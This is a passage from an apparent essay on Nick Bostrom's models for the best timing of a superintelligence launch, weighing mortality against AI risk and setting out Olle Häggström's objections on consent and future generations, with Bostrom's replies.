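At first, waiting lowers the risk at a rate of 10 percentage points a year. It also exposes people to a 2.5% yearly chance of dying before the launch, but the launch would succeed only half the time, so the expected loss is 1.25 points. The benefit of waiting no longer exceeds the loss when 0.2 × p = 0.025 × (1 − p), where p is the risk at launch. This gives p = 0.025/0.225, or 11%. The risk falls to that level after 7.5 years. Bostrom's formula also includes the years that people live before the launch, and gives 7.7 years.

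The 2.5% rate overstates the harm of waiting because it is based on a risk of death that never changes with age. Most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile for about 13 years, until the risk from AI was about 4%. The best wait for people now alive is probably between the waits calculated from the two rates, since their death rate will rise as they age.

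People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. In the same example, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch after two years, at a 33% risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than nine years, until the risk falls to 8%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He argues that society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off.

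His later models add considerations to the simple ones. The table shows the best waiting time in four of the later models, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Model | Risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
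| Discounts future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | Never launch |
| Makes life after the launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Gives extra life diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | Launch at once |

Giving less weight to future years favours caution, because most of the promised centuries of life are far away. The prospect of a better life after launch favours launching sooner. Both very slow and very fast safety research favour an early launch, since waiting gains almost nothing if research is slow, and fast research soon achieves most of what it can. Even in the last model, people who began with a 50% risk and waited 8.4 years would face a risk of about 21% at launch, twice the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

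### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the system and use it to help with the research. He supposes the risk would fall at 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. Those 16 months would cut the risk almost in half. Five years of earlier research, with the risk falling at 5% a year, would cut it by only 23%.

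His advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it. In one of his scenarios, AGI would arrive in five years by default. If people could set the pace and the initial risk were 20% or 50%, they would do best to build AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months. An initial risk of 50% would have fallen to about 26% by launch.

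In another version, developers test the system repeatedly during the pause and launch once the results are reassuring enough. This works better than fixing a date in advance, although the hypothetical tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Gan's model usually favours an early pause, so Bostrom's advice is better only if having the finished system makes safety research much more productive. Developers would also have to be able to stop once they had AGI. Bostrom observes that the leading companies are only months apart, and that a leader who pauses alone can wait only until a rival catches up. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive development underground or become a permanent ban. And the system would have to stay contained while people studied it, but the attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that it would.

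Bostrom writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch it, because most people alive today would live to benefit. Supporters of narrower AI hope for medical progress of this kind. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, partly because clinical trials take time, yet in his models superintelligence lowers death rates as soon as it launches.

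### If future people count

The impersonal view also counts people who might exist later. Bostrom took this view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

Suppose that humanity could last a billion years, each as valuable as any other. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over a millionth of a percentage point. A ten-million-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just over one percentage point. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a later paper in which Bostrom valued cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more, which exceeds the 62 million people who die in a year.

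On this view, the main danger of waiting is that humanity might die out from some other cause first. If the chance of this is assumed to be 0.1% a year, using that figure instead of the 2.5% mortality rate in the simplified example gives the best time to launch for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

| Who counts | Launch risk falls by 20% a year | Launch risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
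| Only people now alive | Wait 7.5 years and launch at 11% | Launch at once at 50% |
| Mainly people who might live later | Wait 23 years and launch at 0.5% | Wait 170 years and launch at 9% |

The two views differ by about 15 years if safety research is fast and by 170 years if it is slow. (Jones found that caring more about the future can also justify a larger gamble, but only where AI lengthens life.)

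Many people probably hold neither view purely. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own expected life for the sake of future generations. When the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, which cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. They would still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves. In none of Bostrom's cases was an immediate launch still best, so a modest concern for later generations is enough to remove most of the reason to hurry.

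### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI, but the paper shocked him. He objects that it measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. An expert could answer that these people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström considers that answer paternalistic, and he rejects such paternalism when everyone could die as a result.

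He also cares about future generations, whom the paper leaves out. Bostrom does allow for people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want an earlier one for their grandparents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

Häggström is also troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants informed "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, is too much to ask.

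Bostrom answered similar criticisms from other readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that it helps to work out separately what each part implies. He agreed that people may want the world not to end, but said that this belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he left for possible future work.

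Häggström anticipates the defence that Bostrom was only exploring one view. He replies that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since a catastrophe might come before the second. Bostrom's wording strengthens this complaint, because in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people do not count.

Bostrom points out that a patient usually makes the final choice about surgery, and that a calculation can inform that choice without settling who should make it. He expects that the process for deciding about AI will probably not be fully legitimate, so he thinks it more useful to ask how people might influence the outcome.

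The comparison to risky surgery is realistic, but it leaves out much of what makes such surgery permissible. Surgeons normally need the patient's agreement, however good the odds, and if the operation fails, only the patient dies. Superintelligence is more like a treatment that might cure one patient but might also kill everyone else in the hospital, including those who refused it.

### Can adding up benefits settle the matter?

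In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A LessWrong reader pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, would produce the same average as a 97% risk of killing everyone. Most people would call the first plan mass murder, but the reader argued that anyone who gives future people some weight should prefer it to the second, because the survivors could have descendants.

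Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if a calculation gives the same result for both. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but expected years of life don't measure whether someone causes a death or merely fails to prevent it, or how the years are shared out. If either matters, adding up the years cannot settle the question.

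An average also doesn't show who gains. Suppose only the richest 3% of people could afford the new medicine, and everyone else still had 40 years left. Average remaining life after a successful launch would be 0.03 × 1,400 + 0.97 × 40 = 80.8 years, which gives a cutoff of about 50%. At that cutoff, the other 97% would face a roughly even chance of death and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that some people might benefit more than others, but leaves that question outside the paper.

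Defenders of the calculation can reply that governments routinely impose risks without unanimous consent, for example when they permit cars or power stations. They can add that the people who would die waiting for a cure never agreed to the delay either. If both choices lead to deaths among people who did not consent, comparing the number of deaths may look like the fairest way to decide.

The reply about cars is weak, because people harmed by ordinary risks can sue, demand compensation or vote to change the rules, and nobody could do any of these things after extinction. The reply about delay is more serious, because people who are dying have a strong claim to a cure, and a society that refuses to pursue one owes them a good reason. But a patient's need for a drug does not normally entitle them to take one that might kill their neighbours. Longer expected life is therefore a reason to ask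 people to accept the risk, but their agreement is still needed.

### What people would agree to

Majority consent also has problems. If 60% of the world's population agreed to a launch, they would be risking the lives of more than three billion people who had not agreed. Young children and people not yet born could not give informed consent. Adults could hardly give it either while experts' estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to 70%. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, or stop a company in one country from going ahead if most people voted against it.

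Häggström's prediction that most people would reject even a 1% risk is a guess. To test it, a poll would have to state the risk, who would receive the longer lives, and how much safer a delay could make the launch, not just ask people whether AI worries them. Even then, the result would only show what people might agree to if asked, not that they had consented.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much the public cares about humanity's future. As evidence that it cares little, one cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another pointed out that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and leave debts to later generations. But people can care less about the future than about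 the present without being indifferent to extinction.

It is also unclear how much people want the much longer lives that Bostrom describes. One reader remarked that societies give life extension almost no priority, and that many people consider it selfish to want it. Bostrom considers a related view, that a life is full after about 70 years and more time adds little. If that were true, superintelligence would bring much less benefit, and the best launch date would be considerably later.

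He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This supports his belief that old people value more life, but it does not show what risk they would impose on others to get it. People making decisions for the patients consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time, which is a reason to ask people what they want before making a much larger decision for them.
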